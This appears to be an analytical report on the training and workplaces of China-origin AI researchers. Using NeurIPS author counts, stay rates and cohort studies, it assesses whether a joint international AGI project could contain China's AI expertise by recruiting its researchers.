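# China's Home-Trained AI Researchers: Where They Study, Where They Work, and Whether a Joint Project Could Contain Their Expertise

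## Why it matters where AI researchers are trained and work

In 2025, about 41 percent of the world's top AI researchers worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022, the United States led China by 46 percent to 27. These figures come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a Carnegie Endowment study that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. Ma and Yang counted researchers as "top" if they had papers at NeurIPS, a large and selective yearly conference on AI research. More than half of these researchers earned their first university degree in China.

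The finding raises a problem for anyone who wants to stop the skills behind frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) from spreading. One old method is to bring people with dangerous know-how into a joint project and treat them well enough that they have no reason to use it elsewhere. Whether that could work in AI depends a good deal on how many such people there are, where they live and how fast universities train more.

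### Inclusion and what it assumes

*Inclusion* means offering a rival's researchers, institutes or government a paid or privileged place in a joint project, so that their expertise is not used or passed on outside it. The model dates from the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991, after which Western states paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work at home, partly through a centre in Moscow. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) describes the centre's task as preventing a "brain drain" to states that wanted such weapons. According to the National Academies, Russia was a party to the 1992 founding agreement, along with the United States, Japan and the European Communities, so the scientists' own government had consented.

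Writers on AI governance draw on nuclear history so often that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews these comparisons as a literature of their own. The idea of including experts in a joint project is easy to borrow because, in AI as in weapons design, a good part of what matters is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and can't get from papers or code. Inspectors can count chips, but nobody can confiscate what an engineer remembers about why the last training run failed, so paying the engineer is one of the few ways left to contain that knowledge.

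The idea appears in AI proposals in two forms, one aimed at individuals and one at states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban research leading towards AI far beyond human ability. It cites Project Overcast, the secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as precedent for controlling researchers "by simply paying them well". Overcast was a rougher kind of inclusion than the Moscow centre, because one government took the experts for itself and their home state had no say.

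Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that the United States and a few allies lead a single project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. Member countries would stop training frontier models outside the project. China would not be a founder, on the presumption that the United States would refuse, but the founders would encourage it to join later. Countries that stayed out would still get cheap, restricted access to the models and a share of the equity if they gave up frontier training. A comment on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, which draws on the example of the international satellite consortium, argues that membership in such a project removes a country's incentive to develop frontier AI by itself.

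If Beijing joined the project and kept its word, the project would not need to find and hire China's researchers one at a time. If Beijing stayed out, the project would have to recruit them individually, probably against the Chinese government's wishes.

Recruiting researchers one by one works only if the country's *pool*, meaning everyone there able to do advanced AI research at a given time, is small enough for the project to cover most of it. The pool must also be slow to refill, or new graduates will replace those who join. This is a problem with a *self-renewing pool*, whose members train both their own replacements and the teachers of those replacements without sending them abroad. A state with such a pool could lose a whole cohort of experts to a foreign project and train another. Including the state itself in the project reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a state that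 later left would still have its universities.

So the studies of where AI researchers train and work are directly relevant to whether inclusion is feasible. They are easy to misread, mostly because they use similar names for different measures.

### Retention rate, stay rate and foreign share

A country's *retention rate* is the share of researchers with a first degree from that country who now work there. Its *stay rate* is the share of foreigners with a doctorate from that country who still live there a given number of years after earning it. A third measure, the share of a country's researchers who are foreign, depends on both how many people the country trains at home and how many arrive from abroad.

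An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose 100 people earn first degrees in country A and all become AI researchers. Of these, 60 go to country B for a doctorate and 40 stay in A. Five years after the doctorates, 54 of the 60 still live in B and 6 have returned to A. B's stay rate for this group is 54 out of 60, or 90 percent. A's retention rate is 46 percent, counting the 40 who never left and the 6 who returned. If B also employs 81 researchers who earned their first degrees in B, then 54 of its 135 researchers, or 40 percent, are foreign.

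Some years later another 100 people graduate in A, and only 30 leave. Twenty-seven of them settle in B and three return. The stay rate is the same as before, but A's retention rate has risen from 46 to 73 percent. The last column of the table shows the later class at twice the size, with nothing else changed.

| | Earlier class of 100 | Later class of 100 | Later class of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave A for a doctorate in B | 60 | 30 | 60 |
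| Still in B five years afterwards | 54 | 27 | 54 |
| B's stay rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Working in A | 46 | 73 | 146 |
| A's retention rate | 46% | 73% | 73% |
| Foreign share of B's researchers | 40% | 25% | 40% |

With the larger class, as many foreigners arrive in B and stay there as before, and they make up the same share of its workforce. An observer in B would notice no change, even though A has more than three times as many researchers at home.

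MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that only 34 percent of the top researchers with Chinese first degrees were in China in 2019. Among those who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88 percent had stayed, though that figure combines recent graduates with veterans, so it is a looser measure than a stay rate taken at a fixed interval. By 2025 the share in China had risen to 69 percent, according to Carnegie, which now continues MacroPolo's series, with no sign of a comparable fall in the share who stay in the United States. The 88 and 69 percent figures are compatible because the first covers only researchers who went to the United States for graduate school, while the second covers all top researchers with Chinese first degrees.

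The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal office that surveys people with doctorates, publishes the official U.S. stay rates. Its *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas* (2025) reports that 83 percent of the recipients from China who graduated between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the United States in 2023, compared with 73 percent of recipients from all countries. These are short-term rates, measured about five years after the degree. NCSES also publishes long-term rates, measured at about ten years. Its figures cover all fields of science and engineering, so they may not match the rates for AI researchers.

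A *returnee* is a researcher with a Chinese first degree who studied or worked abroad and now works in China. China's retention rate includes both returnees and people who never left, so it is hard to tell from a rise in the rate which group grew. In the invented example, the number of returnees fell from six to three while the retention rate rose by 27 points.

### Snapshots and cohorts

Most of the headline figures come from *snapshot studies*, which record where a group of people are at one date. The NeurIPS counts for 2019, 2022 and 2025 are three snapshots. Each covers a new set of authors, although Ma and Yang describe the series as longitudinal and it applies one method over six years. China's share could have risen by fourteen points without any researcher moving between countries, if enough newcomers at Chinese universities had their first papers accepted.

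The conference also grew, from 2,671 accepted papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), to 5,823 in 2025. Many of the researchers in the 2025 group will therefore be new, and some of the shift between countries reflects who joined.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) is a *cohort study*, meaning that it follows the same people over time. It identified the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were then at American institutions, and checked where they were six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions. This is good evidence against a mass return by researchers already settled in America. The study doesn't cover people who were still in school in 2019 or had already chosen to stay in China, because the sample excluded both groups. Sheehan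 and Zhuang acknowledge this gap and look to the 2022 snapshot for signs that fewer Chinese researchers are coming to America in the first place.

Sources also differ on what counts as "working in" a country. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) assigned people to the country where their employer has its headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as American. Sheehan and Zhuang also chose their hundred by headquarters. MacroPolo's figure of 34 percent in China, however, is based on where people physically were. Physical location is probably the better guide to whether expertise is leaking across borders, and headquarters to who directs the work.

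### The first degree as a stand-in for origin

None of these conference studies records nationality. They rely on what researchers disclose about themselves. The 2025 count used the career histories, from first degree to current employer, that authors enter on OpenReview, the website through which they submit papers (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The studies treat the country of the first degree as the country of origin, which is reasonable because most people go to university where they grew up. A *Chinese-origin researcher* is therefore someone whose first degree is from a university in China. Sheehan and Zhuang call this a rough proxy. Government surveys can be more accurate because respondents report their citizenship, which NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay* uses to group them.

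*美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares two careers that show how the first-degree rule classifies researchers. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and is now a professor at MIT, so he counts as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but counts as American because she went to university at Princeton.

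MacroPolo acknowledged this error in 2019 and tried to reduce it by using the location of a researcher's high school when it could find one. The error is presumably more common among students whose families can afford to send them abroad at eighteen. A Chinese student who goes to college in the United States and later returns to work in Shanghai appears in the data as an American who moved to China, not as a returnee. In the other direction, a Pakistani student with a bachelor's degree from Beijing counts as Chinese-origin, as does a Tsinghua graduate who became an American citizen twenty years ago.

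Where researchers earned their first degrees is close to the right measure for judging whether China's universities can replenish the supply of AI researchers. But it is a poor guide to which researchers the Chinese government could forbid from joining a foreign project, because a state's power over a person depends on citizenship and residence, and often on family.

### From a first degree to the frontier

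NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, held its 39th yearly meeting in 2025. NeurIPS (2025) reports about 26,000 registrations, compared with an attendance of 3,852 ten years earlier. After peer review, the conference accepted 21.6 percent of submitted papers in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022. MacroPolo inferred from such rates that NeurIPS authors are roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. This inference is loose because the rates apply to papers, not people. Papers at the 2025 conference had more than four authors on average, some of them students near the start of a doctorate, while engineers who train large models at companies and publish nothing are not counted. MacroPolo warned that a single conference gives an incomplete picture.

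The authors are better understood as the group from which frontier researchers come. Students learn mathematics and programming in a first degree. During a doctorate, which usually takes four to six years, they learn from a supervisor how to choose a problem, run experiments and get the results through peer review. In a first job at a strong laboratory, they gain experience that a university can seldom provide, above all practice with very large training runs alongside colleagues who have seen them go wrong. At this last stage they acquire much of the tacit knowledge that inclusion in a joint project is meant to contain.

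The doctorate is also when many researchers have changed countries. MacroPolo found that most of the foreign researchers at American institutions had first come for graduate school. They then tended to stay for laboratory jobs, since for a long time nearly all the best ones were in America. Sheehan told KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to go to the United States, but that by 2025 there were plenty of chances to do frontier work in China. Some who did go have taken their experience back to China, including Yao Shunyu, an OpenAI researcher who moved to the Chinese internet company Tencent.

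Yang Zhilin trained in both China and the United States. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* (2026) traces several of China's AI leaders to one university laboratory, where the computer scientist Tang Jie taught Yang more than a decade ago. Yang finished a first degree at Tsinghua in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. For China's pool of AI researchers to renew itself, students as good as Yang would have to be able to complete their training in China, and eventually so would the professors who supervise them.

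## Counts of conference authors: a growing share trained in China and working there

The NeurIPS author counts are the longest-running record of how close China has come to training its own researchers from start to finish. MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025, began the counts with the 2018 conference.

The procedure has changed little. Analysts sample one year's authors and count graduate students as working at their universities.

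### The counts from 2018 to 2022

The first count was rough because it relied on a small sample. Excluding papers with oral presentations, the 2018 conference had 3,824 authors, 1,087 of them with Chinese surnames. MacroPolo looked up a random 69 of the 1,087 and estimated that about 955 authors, a quarter of the total, came from China. A third of these worked at Chinese institutions and 59 percent at American ones, so those at Chinese institutions made up roughly 8 percent of all authors. One result, the share of those with American graduate degrees who had stayed in America, was based on 14 people, and MacroPolo put its margin of error at 22 points either way.

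The 2019 sample was larger, at 675 authors, and covered all countries. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 29 percent of the sample had first degrees from China, 20 percent from the United States and 17 percent from Europe. China was already the largest source of top researchers, but only 11 percent of the sample worked at Chinese institutions, compared with 59 percent at American ones. Of the Chinese-origin researchers, 56 percent were at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones.

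Students were even more concentrated in America. MacroPolo calculated from the 2019 data that if the United States withdrew the visas of all its Chinese students and they went home, the number of top-tier AI students in China would more than triple. America must therefore have had more than twice as many top-tier students from China as China had itself. On this evidence, China in 2019 was far from training its own next generation of senior researchers, because most of them were doing their doctorates in another country.

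MacroPolo found that 47 percent of the authors at the 2022 conference had first degrees from China, a much larger share than in 2019. It linked the increase to the country's efforts to supply its own growing AI industry. More Indian researchers were also staying at home. Nearly all of them had gone abroad in 2019, but a fifth were working in India in 2022.

### The 2025 counts

For the 2025 edition, the Carnegie Endowment used AI tools to trace the careers of more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors, or about 40 percent. The previous edition used a much smaller random sample. 凤凰网 gives the exact number traced for 2025 as 10,280. According to Stan, people checked the results.

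The Carnegie Endowment reports that China's retention rate of 69 percent was still below those of the United States (89 percent) and South Korea (77 percent), but above Europe's (60 percent). The table shows the three main counts, with Sheehan and Zhuang's percentages for 2019 and Carnegie's for the later years.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
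| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| China's retention rate | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |

*The Economist* did its own analysis of the 2025 authors and got similar results. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of them had started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, and that nearly 70 percent of those had stayed. 凤凰网 gives the first figure as 51 percent and adds that nine of the ten universities where the most authors had earned first degrees were Chinese. Tsinghua ranked first, with 4 percent of all authors, compared with 1 percent for MIT. Even Tsinghua had taught only about one in thirteen of the Chinese-origin authors, so a foreign project could not reach most of them by working with one or two universities.

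The sources differ on some numbers. For 2019, MacroPolo found 34 percent of Chinese-origin researchers in China, counting by physical location, while Sheehan and Zhuang found 37 percent, counting by institution.

The disagreement over 2022 is larger and harder to explain. Sheehan and Zhuang give the American share as 42 percent and the Chinese share as 28, while the Carnegie Endowment gives 46 and 27. The treatment of headquarters doesn't seem to explain the difference this time. American companies run large laboratories abroad, so a count by institution should make the American share higher, but Sheehan and Zhuang's figure is the lower of the two. Perhaps Carnegie recalculated the older data when it prepared the new edition, for instance by keeping only authors whose whole careers it could trace. America's share seems to have fallen after 2022 by 12 points if we start from Carnegie's figure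 and by 8 if we start from Sheehan and Zhuang's, while the choice makes almost no difference to the change in China's share.

### Two causes of about equal weight

In these samples, nearly everyone who works in China also took a first degree there. The share of top researchers working in China is therefore close to the product of two numbers, the share with Chinese first degrees and China's retention rate:

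- 2019: 0.29 × 0.37 = 10.7 percent
- 2022: 0.46 × 0.57 = 26.2 percent
- 2025: 0.57 × 0.69 = 39.3 percent

MacroPolo reported a share of 10.6 percent for 2019. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives 27.1 percent for 2022 and 40.6 percent for 2025. The product differs from these shares by at most about one percentage point.

Growth in the share of authors with Chinese first degrees and growth in retention contributed about equally to the rise of nearly 29 points in China's share. If retention had stayed at 37 percent while the share with Chinese first degrees grew to 57 percent, China's share would have reached 21 percent. If the share with Chinese first degrees had stayed at 29 percent while retention grew to 69 percent, China's share would have reached 20 percent. Each change alone therefore adds about 10 points. The other 9 points come from the two changes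 together, because the higher retention rate applied to a larger group. Dividing those 9 points evenly attributes 14.8 points (52 percent of the rise) to the growth in authors with Chinese first degrees and 13.8 points (48 percent) to the growth in retention.

The split is close to half and half for both 2019–2022 and 2022–2025, and it stays close with MacroPolo's 34 percent for 2019 or *The Economist*'s 51 percent for 2025.

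A joint project that hired researchers away from China would directly affect only retention. Even if it brought retention all the way back down to 37 percent, China would keep about 21 percent of the world's top authors, twice its share in 2019, because 57 percent would still start out at Chinese universities. That 57 percent reflects many years of school and university teaching, and a foreign employer has little influence over it.

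Retention can rise or fall more quickly, and part of its increase isn't specific to China. MacroPolo found that 42 percent of top researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down 13 points from 2019. Among researchers from countries other than China, the share working at home rose from about half to about three-fifths. China's rate rose by 20 points over the same period, so something specific to China also contributed.

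The gap between the product and the reported share consists of people who work in China but took their first degrees elsewhere. In 2025 they made up about 1 percent of the sample, or somewhat over a hundred people, and some of those will be Chinese citizens who went abroad for college. So far, China has built its position almost entirely with graduates of its own universities. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, which China has introduced over the past two years to attract foreigners, but it may be too early for these to affect a count of 2025 authors.

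### Where the American share went

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the proportion of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by another 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. That doesn't fit with reading the table as evidence that Chinese researchers are leaving America for China.

That proportion varies a little by source. For 2019, Sheehan and Zhuang give 27 percent of researchers at American institutions, while MacroPolo calculated that America would lose 29 percent of its top researchers if everyone from China had to leave. MacroPolo's figure covers people who study or work in the United States, so it presumably leaves out staff at American companies' European laboratories, few of whom are likely to be from China. For 2022, KrASIA reports 38 percent. Adding Carnegie's 4 points gives about 42 percent for 2025.

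The next table uses these proportions to divide the American share by where people took their first degrees. Each figure is a percentage of all authors in that year's sample, in America or elsewhere. The 2022 column uses Carnegie's figure of 46 percent for the American total, and the 2025 column is an estimate.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese first degree, working in China | 11 | 26 | 39 |
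| Chinese first degree, working in the US | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| American first degree, working in the US | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| First degree from another country, working in the US | 25 | 12 | 8 |

Researchers from China who work in America have stayed at around a sixth of the world total. The American share fell mainly because researchers from third countries, such as India and the European states, became a much smaller part of the total. Americans account for most of the rest of the fall. The group in the top row, people who started in China and work there, more than tripled.

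These are shares of a conference that grew fourfold. If the number of authors per paper stayed roughly constant, the number of authors working in the United States more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, while the number working in China rose about fifteenfold.

The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the number of people in the sample who work in each country minus the number who took their first degrees there. For China, that is 40.6 percent of 10,280 minus a little over 57 percent of 10,280. The loss of 1,729 therefore built up over whole careers rather than in a single year, and it includes people who left China twenty years ago.

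China's net loss hardly changed as a share of the sample, at 18 percentage points in 2019, 19 in 2022 and 17 in 2025. But people with Chinese first degrees became a much larger share of the sample over those years, so the loss fell from nearly two-thirds of them to less than a third. America's net gain shrank from 39 points in 2019 to 21 in 2025, again largely because of the third countries.

Carnegie also measures the balance by comparing the number of Chinese-origin researchers in America with the number of American-origin researchers in China. The Straits Times reports that the ratio was 30 to 1 in 2025. In 2022 it was 46 to 1, but that ratio must rest on very few people, so the drop may not be significant. In a sample the size of the 2019 one, about 120 researchers from China would have been in America, and a ratio of 46 to 1 would then mean two or three Americans in China. One more or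 one fewer would have changed the ratio drastically. The 2025 ratio is more reliable, since it implies about 50 people with American first degrees in China.

### Who is missing from the samples

Sampling error is far too small to explain the rise in the share working in China from 11 percent in 2019 to 41 percent in 2025. The 2019 share is based on 675 people and is accurate to within about 2 points. The 2019 retention rate of 37 percent is based on fewer than 200 people and is accurate to within about 7 points. The corresponding errors for 2025 are around 1 point.

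A larger sample doesn't help if the people in it differ from those left out. The 2025 study covers only authors with full career histories, from first degree to current employer. Authors fill in these histories themselves, and a doctoral student about to look for a job may keep a more complete profile than a senior engineer at a company. If so, the sample contains too many students and academics and too few company researchers, which would tend to lower the American share.

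The rankings of institutions provide slight evidence that company researchers were less likely to have complete profiles. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, looked at the affiliations on every accepted paper rather than a sample. KrASIA, citing their organisation's data, reports that Tsinghua came first and Google second, followed by Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the Carnegie sample, Stan reports, the top three were Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST. Google had been first in 2022. Google's lower rank in the sample than in the full data fits this explanation, but the two rankings may count authors in different ways.

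China led by 6.4 points among the 40 percent of authors whom Carnegie traced. The two countries would be level overall if the United States led by a little over 4 points among the remaining 60 percent, which is not an extreme assumption. *The Economist*'s lower figure for Chinese origin, 51 percent, also suggests a narrower lead. With a retention rate of 70 percent, it gives about 36 percent working in China, only slightly above the 34 percent that Carnegie found in the United States.

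But the full data also point to a very strong Chinese presence. Praas and colleagues name Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs of the research at the conference, which would be hard to explain if China were still anywhere near its 2019 position. The claim that China has gone from a minor employer of such people to a rival of the United States therefore doesn't depend on who filled in a web form. The stronger claim, that China has overtaken America among NeurIPS authors, is probably right but does depend on that.

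### What a conference paper measures

The meaning of the count has changed as the conference has grown. KrASIA reports that the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. (Carnegie's total of 5,823 accepted papers is higher, probably because it includes papers from the conference's smaller separate tracks.) KrASIA's figures give an acceptance rate of about 25 percent, close to the 22 percent of 2019, but the number of submissions had more than tripled. Nobody knows whether the average author submitting in 2025 was better or worse than in 2019.

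MacroPolo's visa figures imply that students made up roughly a third, or a little less, of top-tier authors in the United States in 2019. Sending home all international students would have removed more than 60 percent of the country's top-tier students and nearly 20 percent of all its top-tier authors. The proportion of students in China in 2025 may well be higher, since universities hold the leading places there.

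Students are the right people to count when asking whether a pool of researchers renews itself. They are a poorer guide to who holds frontier expertise now, because a second-year doctoral student who is the fourth author of one accepted paper counts as much as someone who has run the training of a large model for five years. A student who stays at Tsinghua for a doctorate also raises China's retention rate today but may take a job in California next year.

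Incentives to publish may also differ between the countries. If Chinese universities give conference papers more weight than American employers do when awarding degrees, jobs and promotions, the same number of able researchers will produce more authors in China. This would exaggerate China's share at any one date, but it would explain the rise since 2019 only if the incentive had become much stronger over those six years.

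Secrecy has the same effect, because the count leaves out company engineers who publish nothing. Google may have lost first place because Chinese universities expanded, because it now publishes less of its work, or for both reasons.

A rough calculation suggests that China's lead over the United States is less certain than the rise in its share of authors. Scaled up to all 25,677 authors, the lead is about 1,600 people. It would vanish if American companies employed 1,600 researchers who would have had papers at the conference under 2019 publishing habits, and Chinese companies employed none. This is quite possible, because the large American laboratories have thousands of technical staff. For China's share to fall back to its 2022 level of 27 percent, the count would have to be missing nearly 13,000 researchers, all outside China, which is about half the number of authors at the conference.

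Of two counts that don't use NeurIPS, one is more favourable to China than the NeurIPS series and the other is more favourable to the United States. 凤凰网 cites a count by the research-data company Digital Science of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Fortune (2026) quotes a Stanford report's finding that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers of any country "by far". Much of the conflict may come from including developers, which favours the country with the larger software industry, whereas Digital Science presumably counts people who publish research. The Stanford report also found that arrivals of such experts in the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, although more were still coming than leaving. Even the count more favourable to the United States therefore shows the same direction of change as the NeurIPS series.

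According to the NeurIPS figures, about 10,400 authors at that conference alone worked in China in 2025. Only a fraction of them can have had frontier experience, but thousands of the others have the training to replace anyone a joint project hired away.

### The most selective group

The 10,400 would matter less if a much smaller group did the decisive work and most of that group lived outside China, as was largely the case a few years ago. An analysis of oral presentations at the 2017 conference, cited by MacroPolo, found that 14 percent of the presenting authors were from China and 1 percent worked at Chinese institutions. In 2018, ten of the 113 presenting authors were from China, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one. About a quarter of the ordinary authors at the time were from China, a much larger share than among the presenting authors.

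MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024) reports that in 2022 people from China made up more than a quarter of the most elite researchers, roughly the top 2 percent, and 47 percent of the wider group. Their share of the top group in 2022 was about the same as their share of the wider group in 2018. If that four-year delay held, they would make up nearly half of the top group by about 2026. Two data points are thin evidence for a regular delay, and the definition of "elite" changed slightly between them. Still, one would expect some delay when a country's researchers are young on average, because people tend to do their most celebrated work some years after their first accepted paper.

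MacroPolo found that in 2022 the United States was still "far and away" the top group's leading destination for work. Carnegie's headline figures for 2025 cover all authors, so they can't show whether this lead has shrunk as the lead in the wider group did. One sign that it may have is that a researcher on the Qwen model team at the Chinese company Alibaba led one of the top papers at the 2025 conference, according to KrASIA. In 2018, none of the ten elite authors from China both worked for a Chinese employer and planned to stay.

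## Following the same people: how many Chinese researchers stay abroad and how many return

China's share of the world's top AI researchers rose by about 30 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, but few of the Chinese researchers already in America returned to China in that time. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 of these researchers, and 87 were still at American institutions after six years. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three to institutions in other countries.

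### The hundred authors of 2019

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for American companies and 40 are professors at American universities. The other six are finishing doctorates or hold temporary postdoctoral research jobs. Many of the 87 moved from universities into industry during the six years. A job change is probably the easiest time to leave the country, but these people chose another American employer.

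With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the true share who stayed was probably between 79 and 92 percent, and the share who went to China between about 6 and 17 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang estimate that around 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to America for doctorates have historically stayed. Their own result is too imprecise to show whether that rate has changed. It is consistent with no change or with departures doubling from 10 to 20 percent, but not with a third of the group going home.

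If the 13 in 100 researchers who left did so at a steady rate over the six years, about 2.3 percent of the remaining group left each year. Counting only moves to China, the rate was about 1.7 percent a year.

Sheehan and Zhuang classified researchers by the institution they worked for, not by where they lived, so a few of the 87 may live in China. Someone who left Microsoft's Beijing laboratory for a Chinese company would count as one of the ten moves to China despite already living there. There can't be many such cases, but even two or three out of ten would matter.

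The ten have had more influence than their number suggests. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large Chinese technology firms, and five became professors at some of China's top universities. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot is one of the founders, and Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups now build their products on the company's Kimi models. Of the 87 who stayed, three founded companies, a much smaller proportion, though the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

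### What the official figures show

The official American stay rates cover far more people. NCSES estimates them every two years from a sample survey. The table gives the rates in selected years for graduates from China, including Hong Kong, who held temporary visas when they finished their degrees.

| Year of survey | Still in the US after about 5 years | Still in the US after about 10 years |
|---|---|---|
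| 2003 | 93% | |
| 2007 | 94% | |
| 2009 | 89% | |
| 2011 | 85% | |
| 2015 | 85% | 90% |
| 2017 | 83% | |
| 2021 | 88% | 81% |
| 2023 | 83% | 85% |

The five-year rates up to 2017 come from the National Science Board's *Five-year stay rates of foreign students on temporary visas receiving S&E doctorates* (2019), where "S&E" means science and engineering. The 2021 rates come from NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024), and the 2023 rates come from NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026).

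In the early 2000s, more than nine in ten stayed for at least five years. Between the last two surveys, the share who had left rose from 12 percent of the 2015–17 graduates (about 1,700 people) to 17 percent of the 2017–19 graduates (2,700 people, by NCSES's count).

The stay rate in 2023 was the same as in 2017, so the 88 percent in 2021 may be the exception, and the drop since then may not be the start of an exodus. China and the United States both restricted travel during the pandemic, which may have kept some graduates in America longer than they had planned. Since 2011, the rate has stayed within a range of about five percentage points.

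The earlier fall, from the low nineties to the mid-eighties, is harder to judge because estimates from before 2011 used different source data and may not be comparable with later ones, according to NCSES's *Stay rates for U.S. S&E doctoral degree recipients with temporary visas* (2026). But *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) gives some reason to think the fall was real, because it used a single survey, from 2017, to compare classes going back to 2000. Ninety-six percent of the Chinese graduates of 2000–01 were still in the United States, compared with 85 percent of those of 2010–11, even though the later graduates had had ten fewer years to leave.

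All these surveys have trouble getting replies from people who have left. Corrigan and colleagues planned to use the 2019 survey but switched to 2017 after the National Science Foundation warned that graduates living abroad were less likely to reply. NCSES publishes no stay rates for 2019, presumably for that reason. If the same problem affects the other years to a lesser degree, the true stay rates are somewhat lower than the published rates.

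Corrigan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that about 50,000 of the 55,000 Chinese nationals (90 percent) who earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics between 2000 and 2015 were living in the United States in February 2017. In a separate study of people with AI doctorates, CSET found that nine out of ten Chinese graduates stayed in the United States for at least five years. According to Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*, this study used career histories rather than graduates' stated plans, and more than 80 percent of AI graduates of all nationalities were still in the country after five years. The AI data end in 2018, so they are good evidence about a time when China had few jobs in leading AI research, but much weaker evidence about the present.

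The official category closest to AI is computer and mathematical sciences, for which NCSES gives stay rates only for all nationalities together. The five-year stay rate fell from 79 percent in 2021 to 75 percent in 2023, while the ten-year rate rose from 63 to 76 percent. The 13-point rise is probably due largely to sampling error, and the four-point fall may be too. Chinese graduates in these subjects presumably stay at higher rates than the average, as they do across science and engineering.

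NCSES also records only whether people live in the United States, so some of the 2,700 may be in Canada or Singapore rather than China. It covers only people who graduated by June 2019. Someone who earned a machine learning doctorate in 2022 won't appear in a five-year rate until about 2027.

### Scientists who keep publishing

Researchers can get around the survey's weaknesses by using graduates' published papers to find out where they are. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, began with a database of about 800,000 American doctoral dissertations in science and engineering from 1980 to 2019. They trained a machine-learning model to match each graduate to later publications. Matching is difficult when thousands of people share a name, as is common among Chinese researchers, so they tested the model on researchers who maintain verified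 lists of their own work. They recorded a departure when a graduate began publishing from an institution in another country.

About 10 percent of all graduates, including Americans, had left after five years, 20 percent after ten and 25 percent after fifteen. Shvadron and colleagues find that these rates have been stable for decades after adjusting for the growing share of foreign students.

They report higher departure rates in AI than in the life sciences. Between 20 and 30 percent of graduates with AI-related dissertations left within fifteen years, compared with less than 20 percent in biotechnology. The overall average was 25 percent, so AI graduates are not unusually likely to leave compared with science graduates in general.

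China has been the most common destination since the mid-2000s. Among the graduates of 2015–19 who left within five years, about half went to Asia, and 40 percent of those who moved to East or South Asia chose China. So roughly a fifth of the leavers, or about 2 percent of all graduates, went to China. A little over 40 percent of all graduates in those years were foreign, and about 36 percent of the foreigners were Chinese, so Chinese nationals were about 15 percent of all graduates. If nearly everyone who moved to China was Chinese, about 13 percent of the Chinese graduates went back within five years. This estimate is crude, but it is close to the official shares of 12 and 17 percent, which come from a completely different method.

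Shvadron and colleagues could follow only people who kept publishing, and the rates they report are for graduates with at least five papers. This is a particular weakness for AI, because a graduate who joined Google or ByteDance and stopped publishing drops out of the sample. The rates therefore mostly describe people in academic careers, who may move more or less often than engineers in industry.

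### A smaller share of newcomers

If people already in America mostly stay, the shift towards China must come largely from newcomers. The number of Chinese students completing American doctorates was still rising in the latest figures, from 17,973 in 2012–15 to 21,735 in 2016–19 and 23,345 in 2020–23, according to NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026).

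The share of Chinese graduates who intended at graduation to stay in the United States fell slightly, from 82.7 percent in 2012–15 to 78.7 percent in 2020–23. The average for all countries rose over the same period, so the decline was not part of a general trend. But the share who already had a definite job or postdoctoral post in the United States rose from 49 to 60 percent, or from about 9,000 graduates to about 14,000.

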